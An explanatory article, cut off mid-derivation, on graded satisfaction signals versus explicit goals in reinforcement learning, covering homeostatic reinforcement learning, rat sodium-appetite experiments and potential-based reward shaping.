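# Graded satisfaction signals as a substitute for explicit goals in biological-style agents

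## What is a satisfaction signal, and how does it differ from an explicit goal?

A satisfaction signal is a number inside an agent that varies by degrees with how fully the agent has met its needs, and that influences what the agent learns or chooses. Relief from hunger is a familiar example. With an explicit goal, the agent holds a description of the desired outcome and can compare that description with the world. Either can produce behaviour that looks purposeful. "Satisfaction" here refers to the signal's function and does not imply that the agent feels anything.

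Suppose two robots have to keep their batteries charged. An engineer gives the first robot the coordinates of the charging station and a routine for driving there when its battery runs low. The second gets a number that improves as its battery fills, and a learning procedure that makes whatever preceded an improvement more likely next time. After enough practice, both robots drive to the station and behave alike. If someone then moves the station across the room, the first robot still drives to the old coordinates, which meets its goal but leaves its battery flat. The second also goes to the old spot at first, but the number doesn't improve there, and in time the robot learns the new route. If someone fits both robots with solar panels, the second may start spending its days at a sunny window, which nobody planned and which the first will never do.

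A full battery is the battery robot's *implicit goal*: the signal favours that outcome, although the robot holds no description of it.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most of the terms for describing the battery robot come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. The *agent* is the part that makes decisions, and whatever it cannot change at will counts as its environment. A *state* is the information the agent has about its situation, an *action* is what it decides to do, and a *policy* is its rule for getting from states to actions. After each step the agent receives a *reward*, which is always a single number. The *return* is the sum of rewards over time. Usually later rewards count for less, and the *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much of its weight a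 reward keeps for each further step of delay:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

A *value function* is the agent's learned estimate of the return that will follow from a state or an action. Suppose that docking gives the battery robot a reward of 1, that nothing else gives any reward, and that γ is 0.9. The return is 1 when the robot is one move from the dock, 0.9 at two moves, 0.81 at three, and about 0.39 at ten. A robot that has learned these values can reach the dock by always moving to the neighbouring spot with the highest value. The values rise toward the dock from every side, so they guide this robot as coordinates guide the other one.

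Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that psychologists use "reward" for an object or event, such as food, while the reward of reinforcement learning corresponds to a signal that neurons produce inside the brain. They therefore split an animal's environment into the outside world and an internal environment, which consists of the animal's own body and the brain systems that generate its reward signals. All of an animal's reward signals arise in this internal environment, so they are inside the animal but outside the "agent", if the agent is only the part that learns and decides.

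### Two distinctions in one contrast

Only one of the two robots holds a description of the outcome. A further difference is whether the signal or goal is graded. These two differences are easily confused, but either can occur without the other.

| | Graded | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Implicit to the agent** | Relief of hunger | A reward of 1 on a success that nobody has disclosed |
| **Explicit to the agent** | A robot that minimises its distance to a stated position | A planner with a goal test, such as checkmate |

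Hunger eases mouthful by mouthful, and an animal can eat its way out of it without any description of a well-nourished body. The learner in the top right cell gets 1 when it succeeds and 0 otherwise, and has to discover what success consists in. For the stated position, Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, give a standard formula from motor control:

reward = −‖x* − f(a)‖²

Here x* is the position the robot's hand should reach and f(a) is where the hand ends up after action a. A miss by 10 centimetres scores −100, a miss by 5 scores −25, and a hit scores 0. The chess planner's test returns only true or false, so a position one move from mate fails it just as the opening position does.

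The rows differ in whether the agent can apply the description to a situation it only imagines. A chess planner can run its checkmate test on a board ten moves ahead, while the learner that isn't told what counts as success has to reach a situation and see whether it receives the 1. Some learners fall between these cases because they build a model of their environment that predicts rewards as well as events. They can also score imagined situations, and their reward predictions work much like a description of the goal, except that they are guesses and may be wrong.

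By definition, a satisfaction signal belongs in the top left cell. This matters for judging arguments in its favour. The argument that an agent can learn from small improvements supports grading in general, because the robot with the stated position can learn from them too.

Rolf and Asada use "goal" more narrowly, to mean a set of equally acceptable world states that an agent desires to bring about by its own action. A full battery qualifies, but mere improvement, such as "more reward", does not, because it specifies no value at which the agent has finished. They also offer a proof that, for a single decision in a given context, any reward or value function can be rewritten as a distance between a hidden goal and a hidden outcome, plus terms that depend only on the context or only on the action. If the proof holds, an analyst can always find a hidden goal of this kind behind a reward, but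 that doesn't mean the agent has found it. A robot could train for years on a reward that its makers know how to rewrite this way and still have only a policy.

### Explicit to whom?

Many needs have a *set point*, the level at which the need is fully met. The engineer who builds the battery robot has to write that level down, say as "100 per cent" in the code that computes the signal. The set point is therefore explicit to her but implicit to the learning part of the robot, which receives only the resulting number. If we count the whole machine as the agent, including this code, then the agent does contain a statement of the set point, but its decision-making never reads it.

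Sometimes no part of a mechanism contains a statement of its goal. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby describes a gas thermostat in which warmth changes the size of a capsule, the capsule moves a lever, the lever moves a gas tap, and the tap controls the flame that warms the capsule. The designer has a temperature in mind, but the device contains only parts arranged so that it settles at that temperature. So a claim that a system "has an explicit goal" needs to specify to whom the goal is explicit.

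Theoretical work on reward separates the designer from the learner for a similar reason. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) frames its problem around a designer named Alice and a learning agent named Bob. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) calls a goal "subjective" when the agent could compute the reward from its own observations, and "objective" when an outside designer, who may see more than the agent does, supplies it. The battery robot's goal is subjective because the robot can sense its own charge. If a manager scores a warehouse robot's tidiness through an overhead camera, that robot's goal is objective, and it may be unable to tell from its own sensors why it received a reward. This distinction doesn't determine whether the agent holds a description of the goal, since the battery robot could compute its reward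 and still represent nothing beyond the number.

"Explicit" also has a weaker sense. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto require that an agent be able to measure its success explicitly and often. A hungry animal can do this by sensing its hunger, even if it has no description of what the hunger is for.

### Target states and success metrics

People also use "goal" to mean either a *target state*, which an agent's actions aim at, or a *success metric*, which is used to score outcomes. For the trained battery robot, the target state is being at the dock in the corner, and the success metric is the return. The robot acquired its target by learning which places led to a high return.

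The roles are easiest to distinguish once learning stops. If the battery robot's policy is frozen and the signal disconnected, it will still drive to the corner. An animal that keeps learning pursues its current targets and revises them at the same time, and it needs the metric for both. To choose between a familiar feeding place and an unexplored one, it needs a common measure to weigh the known return against what it might find out.

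The chess planner aims at checkmate and also uses it to score the result, so its goal and its satisfaction signal are the same. Economic theory often treats utility this way, as a score attached to outcomes the person already wants. That works well enough when we can take those wants as given, but it doesn't explain how the person came to have them.

There can also be more than one metric. In the framework of Singh and colleagues, a *fitness function* scores an agent's whole life, as reproductive success does for an animal, while the agent itself learns only from the signals that a *reward function* supplies along the way. Evolution, or a designer, searches for the reward function that will lead a learning agent to high fitness.

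The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in his *reward hypothesis* that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well ..." maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The scalar signal is a single number, called the reward, and its cumulative sum is called the return. The hypothesis is about how goals can be scored, and it leaves open what target states an agent will form when trained on the score. In their teaching slides, Sutton and Barto ask whether such a signal is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

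### Needs, errors and limits: the idea before 1960

The idea that internal signals can replace a stated purpose is older than reinforcement learning. Its physiological root is *homeostasis*, Walter Cannon's term for how a body keeps its internal conditions roughly constant. One of Ashby's examples is blood sugar, whose concentration should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. When it drops below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, the liver turns stored glycogen into glucose, and appetite grows. When it rises too high, the pancreas secretes more insulin and the kidneys excrete the excess.

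The American psychologist Clark Hull turned this picture into a theory of learning. In Singh and colleagues' summary, a bodily deficit creates a *drive*, such as hunger or thirst, which energises behaviour. A fall in the drive reinforces whatever the animal has just done. Stimuli that regularly precede the fall become reinforcing too, so the animal eventually works for them even when they meet no bodily need. The fall in drive is a satisfaction signal, and later authors wrote it as a formula in which reward equals the fall in a single number. Engineers still use this scheme when they monitor a robot's fuel or temperature and reward the robot for reducing a deficit.

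Hull's larger claim, that all motivation derives from such deficits, held up poorly against the evidence Singh and colleagues review. Under some conditions hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new ones. Monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Animals with no deficit worked hard for electrical stimulation of the brain. A learned association with food is an unlikely explanation for curiosity, because children explore very soon after birth, before much of that learning could have happened. Exploration also stays rewarding without renewed pairing with food, whereas a learned reinforcer fades. These findings count against Hull's list of needs but do little to undermine the mechanism, since evolution could have made novelty rewarding in itself, as Singh and colleagues conclude.

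Engineers arrived at a different account during the Second World War. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. They published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, who was Cannon's chief collaborator according to *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*. The essay's central proposal is that purposeful behaviour depends on negative feedback, in which the remaining gap between a thing and its goal controls what it does next. A target-seeking torpedo has a purpose in this sense, but a clock does not, because its movement, however orderly, isn't directed towards a final condition. Feedback can fail when a machine overcorrects, swinging further with each correction and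 missing its target. The essay compares this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth.

The error in a torpedo only steers its present movement, whereas a fall in Hull's drive changes what the animal will do on later occasions. A satisfaction signal may do either or both. The 1943 essay's definition of purpose also doesn't distinguish explicit goals from implicit ones, because Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately studied only inputs and outputs and set internal organisation aside. They called behaviour "purposeful" if it could be interpreted as directed at a goal, so the coordinate robot and the trained battery robot would both count as purposeful.

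Ashby gave the homeostatic idea its most general form when he proposed that behaviour is adaptive if it keeps an organism's *essential variables*, such as blood sugar or body temperature, within physiological limits. He applied this definition to learned behaviour as well as reflexes. A kitten seeing a fire for the first time may stalk it, sniff at it or walk into it. An experienced cat sits where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold, and moves as the fire grows or dies down. The definition doesn't require the cat to have a description of the right temperature.

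To show that a machine could find such behaviour for itself, Ashby built the homeostat, an electromechanical device that he tested successfully in March 1948, according to the University of Illinois Archives. It consisted of linked units, each with a magnet and a needle that currents from the other units could deflect. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat*, when a disturbance pushed a critical variable outside its limits, the machine changed its own structure in steps and stopped only when it found a behaviour that kept the variable within them. An observer may read those limits as the machine's goal. But the stopping rule was all-or-nothing, similar to what Herbert Simon later called satisficing, or seeking an outcome that is good enough. The homeostat therefore belongs with the learner whose success condition is undisclosed, and differs from hunger, which is graded.

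## How does relieving a need produce goal-directed behaviour?

In most reinforcement learning, a designer decides which events earn a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead derive the reward from the state of the animal's body. They express Hull's theory of drive reduction as a formula and use the result as the reward in a standard learning algorithm. Their theory, homeostatic reinforcement learning, lets us work out exactly how relief steers an agent towards an implicit goal.

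### A space of needs

Give each of an animal's regulated variables, such as glucose, water and body temperature, an axis of its own. The animal's internal state at any moment is then a point, H = (h₁, h₂, …, h_N). The state in which every need is fully met is another point, the set point H*. Drive measures how far apart they are:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The formula raises the size of each deviation to the power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root. When n and m are both 2, drive is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. When both are 1, it is the sum of the deviations, which the 2014 paper mistakenly calls Euclidean. Keramati and Gutkin's *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), which contains the first version of the theory, gives the correct values.

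A meal or a drink shifts the internal state by some amount K. The homeostatic reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Food produces a positive reward when it moves a hungry animal closer to its set point, but a negative reward when it moves a full animal past that point, because the drive then rises.

The exponents determine how the animal trades one need against another. Suppose one animal is short 4 units of food but has enough water, and another is short 2 units of each. Each animal's deficits total 4 units, but if drive is the sum of the squared deficits (n = 2, m = 1), the first has a drive of 16 and the second a drive of 8. This drive is convex, so it rises more steeply as a deficit grows. One unit of food lowers the first animal's drive from 16 to 9, a reward of 7, and the second's from 8 to 5, a reward of 3. An agent that learns from such rewards gains most by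 reducing its largest deficit, so it tends to keep its needs in balance without being instructed to.

Keramati and Gutkin get four further effects by requiring n > m > 1. The table shows the calculations for n = 4 and m = 2.

| Food lacking | Water lacking | Food eaten | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
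| 4 | 4 | 1 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 4.3 |

A bigger meal earns more, and a hungrier animal gets more from the same meal. Thirst makes food less rewarding. The second unit of food also adds less than the first, which makes the animal averse to risk: two certain units are worth 12, while a coin toss between nothing and four units is worth 8 on average. (The 2011 paper prints the condition on m and n the other way round. With that order a hungrier animal would value a mouthful less, so the later version must be the intended one.)

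Animal evidence supports each of these effects. When each food reward requires more lever presses than the last, rats persist longer if the rewards are larger or if they are hungrier. Calcium deprivation reduces the appetite for phosphorus, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. But Keramati and Gutkin chose the formula's exponents to produce these patterns, so the match is weaker support than a successful prediction would be. They also offer some predictions. For example, in their model the reward rises with the size of the meal, peaks where the meal exactly fills the deficit, and then falls, whereas in older models that multiply meal size by the level of deprivation, it rises linearly with meal size.

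### What the rewards add up to

A single homeostatic reward registers only whether things have improved since the last step. The purpose shows up when we add the rewards into a return. Writing D₀ for the starting drive, D₁ for the drive one step later, and so on, the return is:

return = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Here D₁ appears twice, once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign and a weight of γ. The two nearly cancel and leave −(1 − γ)D₁. In the same way D₂ leaves −(1 − γ)γD₂. Only the first drive and the last have no partner. For an episode of T steps, the sum therefore collapses, or "telescopes", into three terms:

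return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2)D_(T−1)) − γ^(T−1)D_T

The agent cannot change the first term, because D₀ is its starting drive. The middle term penalizes the agent for every step it spends away from the set point, in proportion to the drive at that step, with early steps penalized more than late ones. To keep this term small, the agent has to reach the set point soon and stay near it. This is its implicit goal, although no individual reward specifies it.

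The last term penalizes stopping with a need unmet. It equals what the middle term would have subtracted if the drive had stayed at its final level forever, so an agent gains nothing by ending the episode early. If the episode never ends and the drive stays bounded, this term shrinks to zero. Because drive is never negative, the return can't exceed D₀, which matters for whether an agent can benefit from tampering with its signal.

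Take a discount factor of 0.9 and a hungry animal whose starting drive is 1. A meal will bring the drive to 0. If the animal eats at once, its only reward is 1 and its return is 1. The identity gives the same answer, since every later drive is zero. If it idles for three steps and then eats, its rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and its return is 0.9³, or 0.729. By the identity, the drive is 1 after each of the three idle steps and 0 after the meal:

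1 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) − 0 = 1 − 0.271 = 0.729

The delay costs the animal 0.271, though it never receives a negative reward.

Without discounting, the middle term disappears and the return is just the starting drive minus the final drive. An animal that nearly starves and then recovers therefore gets the same return as one that eats at once. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an animal has to discount future rewards if reward is to keep its body stable. This gives a reason for discounting, which can otherwise look like impatience.

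### When seeking reward and seeking stability coincide

Their central proof compares all the paths from a given internal state to the set point. The drive is zero at the end of each path, so the return on each is D₀ − (1 − γ)S, where S is the discounted sum of the later drives. Since D₀ is the same for every path and 1 − γ is positive, the path with the largest return has the smallest S. The behaviour that collects the most reward is therefore the behaviour that best keeps the body stable.

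The proof requires a discount factor below 1 and paths that end at the set point. The second condition can be relaxed, because the final term also vanishes on an endless path with a bounded drive. The identity holds on every path, so it also holds for averages over paths when outcomes are random. But the exact match depends on a constant discount factor. Under hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight of a reward drops quickly at first and slowly later, every later drive still lowers the return, but with different weights from those in S. The best path for one sum may therefore not be the best for the other.

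In the basic model, the body doesn't change while the agent is idle, so an agent could reach its set point once and never act again. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) points this out and presents a continuous-time version in which the internal state drifts on its own and tired agents have to rest. It reports that the equivalence between reward and stability still holds. Drift doesn't affect the telescoping sum, because the algebra is the same whatever changed the drive, but it means the agent has to keep meeting its goal instead of finishing it once.

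An animal that learns this way may still not find the best behaviour, or may die before learning it. No animal can learn from repeated experience that a fatal fever is bad. Keramati and Gutkin address this problem with a simulated agent that starts out knowing nothing, 30 units from its set point, and moves one unit up or down at each step. At first it moves at random, but ten random moves in the same direction happen only about once in a thousand tries. Whenever it turns back, it passes through states where it has already learned which direction makes things worse. In a million steps the agent never strayed more than 40 units from the set point, and the largest deviation among 100,000 agents over 1,500 steps was 61. This protection depends on small steps, so it wouldn't help an animal that can poison itself with one bite.

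The equivalence also covers only rewards that correspond to a regulated variable. Keramati and Gutkin leave novelty and social rewards as open problems, so the formula still does not account for curiosity, which was a problem for Hull's theory. They accept that animals sometimes sacrifice their own stability for their young.

### Acting before the need arises

Hull's theory could not easily explain why animals eat, drink or shiver before they have a deficit to relieve. An animal that raises its temperature in advance increases its drive, which should be punishing under the theory. The behaviour makes sense if the animal learns from the return (its cumulative future reward) and not just from the next reward, because a small deviation now can prevent a large one later.

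Keramati and Gutkin here mainly model data from a rat experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham. Each day the rats received a distinctive cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The experimenters measured the rats' temperature 30, 60, 90 and 120 minutes after the injection. On the first day it fell clearly below normal, but over eight days the fall gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance, and now there was no ethanol to offset the warming. After four sessions of the cue alone, this response had weakened, and ethanol again caused a larger drop in temperature.

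In the simulation, an agent that perceives the cue can either start a warming response or do nothing, and the ethanol arrives an hour later either way. The reward for each choice is the discounted sum of falls in drive over the next 24 hours. Averaged over 500 agents, the warming response became more frequent, the drop in temperature faded, and the temperature overshot when the ethanol did not arrive. This matches the pattern in the rats' results, but Keramati and Gutkin report no statistic for how closely the numbers agree. They also built the warming response into the agents, which only had to learn when to use it.

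*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), a review of the field, describes a related simulation in which a bell warns an animal of cold, and the animal learns to shiver at the bell but not at other times. An agent that minimises the discounted sum of drives can also accept a deviation in one variable now to reduce a deviation in another later. During an infection, for example, the body lets its temperature rise because the fever helps bring the immune system back to normal. A simple thermostat would counteract the fever because it reacts only to the present error.

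### By mouth or by stomach tube

Another old objection to drive reduction is that food that bypasses the mouth often fails to reward an animal, even though it meets the need. Rats soon learn to run down an alley for milk they can drink, but after several trials they show no such eagerness for milk delivered straight into the stomach.

Keramati and Gutkin reply that an animal can't wait for digestion before it learns, so it has to estimate from taste and other sensations how much a mouthful will change its internal state, H. If K̂ is this estimate, the reward is D(H) − D(H + K̂). The animal learns from this reward, but its fullness depends on K, the change that the food actually produces in its body.

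One test of the idea is a simulation of an experiment by David McFarland. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water into the mouth for one group and through a tube into the stomach for the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and pecked it more and more, then gradually less. The second group never adopted it. In the simulation, pecking increases because the animal learns what the yellow key does, then decreases because its thirst wears off. A learning model with a fixed reward would produce only the increase, and a purely homeostatic model only the decrease.

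Again, the model matches the data only in shape. Keramati and Gutkin also set K̂ to the true amount for water by mouth and to zero for water by tube, so they built the difference between the two groups into the model. Another finding supports the split between taste and fullness more independently. When animals got their water by both routes in various proportions, the total amount determined when they stopped. But some information about K evidently also reaches the learning system from inside the body. Grove and colleagues (2022), cited by Yoshida and colleagues, separated the effects of drinking from the later effects of absorption and found that mice can learn to prefer fluids that rehydrate them better.

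If taste stands in for nourishment, a misleading taste can distort behaviour. An animal will work for saccharin, which has no calories, because its sweetness makes the animal overestimate how nourishing it is. For very palatable food, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus T to the reward of each helping. When drive is the squared distance from a single set point and each helping provides K units of nourishment, this bonus has exactly the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). It therefore moves the agent's implicit goal without changing the stated set point. With T = 4 and K = 1, the agent behaves as if it needed two more units than it does. In their simulation, a hungry agent settled at the set point on ordinary food but above it on equally nourishing palatable food.

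### Larger environments and real bodies

These simulated worlds are tiny, with a handful of states and two or three actions. The 2025 review lists attempts to scale up the method with deep learning, in which a neural network estimates values or chooses actions in place of a table of stored numbers. Naoto Yoshida built agents that learn from images or streams of sensor readings and choose among a few separate actions. He and colleagues later trained agents with continuous control of a simulated body. One of these agents combined images with other senses. The agents had to move to find food, and coordinated whole-body movement developed as a by-product of regulating their internal state. Another project applied the approach to a physical robot.

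Dulberg and colleagues (2023) used several learners instead of one with a combined drive. Each learned to satisfy one need, and they competed over the next action. The review reports that this arrangement was more efficient in complex environments.

The list shows that homeostatic reward can train networks that take rich inputs and control many joints. It is weaker evidence of how the method compares with an ordinary hand-written reward, because Yoshida and colleagues give few performance details and much of the work is by the review's first author. They also mention a formal link to reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning.

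### A cue that changes value overnight

An agent that has learned from homeostatic reward often stores only the resulting values. This is efficient as long as its needs stay roughly as they were during learning. When a need changes, the old values are wrong, and the simplest kind of learner can correct them only through new experience.

Suppose an animal has learned that a cue leads to unpleasantly salty water and has stored a value of −1 for the cue. Its body then runs short of sodium, so the same water would now be worth +1. If each tasting closes a fifth of the gap between the stored value and the new one, the stored value goes from −1 to −0.6, −0.28, −0.02 and 0.18. The animal has to taste the water four times before the cue attracts it, but it may never taste the water while it still avoids the cue.

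One remedy is to store separate values for each internal state, so that "cue while short of sodium" has its own entry. Keramati and Gutkin note in their 2011 paper that the number of combinations soon makes learning impractical unless the agent can generalise across them. The entry would also be blank for any need the animal has never felt.

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall, each accompanied by its own sound. One lever was followed by a squirt of salt solution about three times as salty as seawater, a second by sugar solution, and a third by nothing. The liquid arrived through a tube implanted in the mouth, so the rats didn't have to press anything. They quickly learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, sometimes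 pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of sodium deficiency. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been in this state before. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, even though the salt solution had tasted disgusting to them every time they had tried it.

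The rats showed no extra interest in the sugar lever and kept ignoring the third one, so general excitement doesn't explain the result. A failure of the original training doesn't explain it either, because the same rats had avoided the salt lever on all the earlier days. When Robinson and Berridge gave them the salt solution again, the rats licked their paws and stuck out their tongues as they do for sugar. Several days later, after their sodium was restored, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever, though they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the deficiency.

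The sample was small, and Robinson and Berridge allow that the earlier training with the sugar lever may have made the rats readier to find another lever attractive. However, similar results with other cues make it unlikely that the effect depends on levers. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment that used tones and recorded from the ventral pallidum, a region deep in the brain that carries signals about reward. Before the rats were sodium-deficient, only the tone for sugar made the neurons fire strongly. Once the rats were deficient, the neurons fired at least as strongly to the tone for salt, again before the rats had tasted any salt in the new state. In older experiments, rats drank a bitter or sour liquid that had once been mixed with salt, even though it no longer contained any.

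### How the value could change without learning

According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Frederick Toates suggested in the 1980s that a learned cue interacts with the animal's current internal state to produce motivation. Zhang and colleagues put this into an equation. When the animal meets the cue, they adjust the cue's value by a factor κ (kappa) that reflects the current state of the body, but the stored value stays the same. Each appetite has its own κ, which equals 1 when the body is in the same state as during learning.

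In one version of the model, κ multiplies the stored reward. That works when hunger makes an attractive cue more attractive, but it can't make a repulsive cue attractive. If κ is 5, a stored value of −1.3 becomes −6.5, which is even more repulsive. For salt, the model therefore adds the natural logarithm of κ instead. The logarithm of 5 is about 1.6, so −1.3 becomes about +0.3. Adding also keeps several salt solutions in their original order of preference, whereas multiplying by a negative number would reverse it.

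This describes the flip compactly, but the modeller sets κ to suit the state of the body, and the equation doesn't derive its size from the deficit. The drive formula gives a simpler explanation if the animal remembers what the cue leads to as well as what it was worth. A rat with normal sodium expects one unit of salt to push it past its set point. With drive equal to the squared deviation, the expected reward is 0 − 1 = −1. A rat that lacks 4 units expects the same unit to reduce its drive from 16 to 9, a reward of +7. The change of sign comes from D(H) − D(H + K̂), with the new H and the old K̂. Keramati and Gutkin proposed in 2011 that Pavlovian responses, which are learned reactions to cues that predict an event, work this way.

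They also argue that their formula covers a case that κ can't. In the ethanol experiment, the rat's temperature is still normal when it meets the cue, so a factor based on its present state can't explain why it starts warming itself, but a prediction of the coming deviation can.

Both explanations require the brain to store something more specific than a value. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats must have kept a sensory memory linking the lever to saltiness, and that their brains recalculated the value of saltiness in the new state. The rats also needed a connection between a salty taste and the body's need for sodium. They can't have learned it from relief, since they had never been short of sodium, so it was presumably innate. This kind of instant revaluation is therefore likely to be limited to needs for which such a connection has evolved.

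The brain evidence is consistent with cue and need acting together. In a separate set of 21 rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. The cue and the deficiency together raised it most in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward circuitry, and also in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. The deficiency alone produced smaller increases in fewer places. Dopamine neurons' response to the taste of salt also varies with need. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, their activity fell below its normal level when rats with enough sodium tasted salt, and rose above the level previously seen for sugar when the rats were deficient. These correlations don't distinguish κ from a fresh calculation of drive.

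Rats don't revalue everything this quickly. In several experiments that Robinson and Berridge cite, rats newly short of sodium failed to choose actions that had earlier earned them salt until they had tasted it in the new state. Keramati and Gutkin's 2011 paper sorts the evidence by type of learning. Habits run on stored values and don't adjust to a specific new need without further learning, although a strong need may make an animal perform all its habits more vigorously. Deliberate choice uses knowledge of what each action leads to, but the animal seems to need to taste the outcome again to learn its new value. Pavlovian responses adjust at once. The division isn't perfectly clean, because sodium deficiency has also made rats press a lever that once delivered salt. Robinson and Berridge explain that such a lever is itself a cue for salt, so the rat is drawn to it and then presses it.

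## What does a graded signal give that a yes-or-no goal does not?

The main benefit of a graded signal is that an agent can learn in fewer tries. Suppose a robot has to open a door by performing ten actions in the right order, with four actions to choose from at each step, and only one of the 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) possible sequences works. If the robot tries sequences at random and finds out only whether the door has opened, it will need about a million ten-action attempts on average, or about half a million if it never repeats a failure. If instead a light comes on after each correct action, and the robot can try again after a wrong one, it needs at most four tries per step, or 40 actions in total.

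In reinforcement learning, a reward that arrives only when the door opens is *sparse*, and one that arrives along the way is *dense*. The light is either on or off, but the number of steps the robot has got right varies by degrees.

The example exaggerates the advantage because the light is never wrong, mistakes carry no penalty, and whether an action is correct doesn't depend on what the robot does later. If a thousand of the million sequences opened the door, random search would need only about a thousand attempts. Whoever wired the light also had to know the sequence already. The comparison applies only to a robot that learns by acting. A robot with an accurate model of the lock could try all million sequences in the model with a yes-or-no test, then open the door on its first real attempt.

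### Adding guidance without changing the goal

A designer can make a sparse reward denser by adding intermediate rewards, which is called reward shaping, but the agent may learn to collect these rewards and neglect the task. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, since part of every circle leads towards the goal.

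Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Their method gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an additional reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Klassen's (2016) slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrate the method with a short track. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If every move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a forward move gives 2 and a backward move gives −1. Going forward and back then gives a net reward of 1, so an agent that repeats this forever collects more than it would by reaching the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a forward move still gains 3 but a backward move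 loses 3. The round trip then gives −2, the same as without shaping.

To see why this works in general, add up the shaping rewards along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes as the homeostatic return did, except that every potential after the first now cancels completely. Whatever the agent does, shaping changes its return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best and a nearly optimal one remains nearly optimal. The cancellation requires the potential to stay bounded if the task never ends, and to be zero at the end if it does. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare potential shaping to the potentials of physics. Height works the same way, since a hiker's net gain depends only on where the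 hike starts and ends.

Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

In their experiments, shaping cut learning time substantially. One task was a grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners, where the agent's moves went as intended 80 per cent of the time. They based the potential on an estimate of how many moves remained. The ideal potential would be the optimal value function, but a designer who knew that would already have solved the task. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't receive them but uses the potential as its starting estimate of value. So potential-based shaping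 is a first guess about which states are good, and experience can correct it.

### The missing discount factor

Drive can serve as a potential too. If Φ = −D, so that a state has a higher potential when needs are better met, the shaping reward for moving from internal state H to H′ is D(H) − γD(H′). The homeostatic reward of Keramati and Gutkin is D(H) − D(H′). The only difference is that shaping multiplies the later drive by the discount factor, but this has a drastic effect. Take a hungry animal with a drive of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9:

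| What the animal does | Return with homeostatic reward | Return with the discount factor added |
|---|---|---|
| Eats at once | 1 | 1 |
| Waits three steps, then eats | 0.729 | 1 |
| Never eats | 0 | 1 |

With the factor added, every idle step earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and idling forever adds up to 1. Every policy earns this same long-run return, so the signal specifies no goal. It still jumps when the animal eats, though, and an observer might well conclude that the animal's goal was to eat.

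We can separate the two parts of the homeostatic reward by rewriting it:

D(H) − D(H′) = [D(H) − γD(H′)] − (1 − γ)D(H′)

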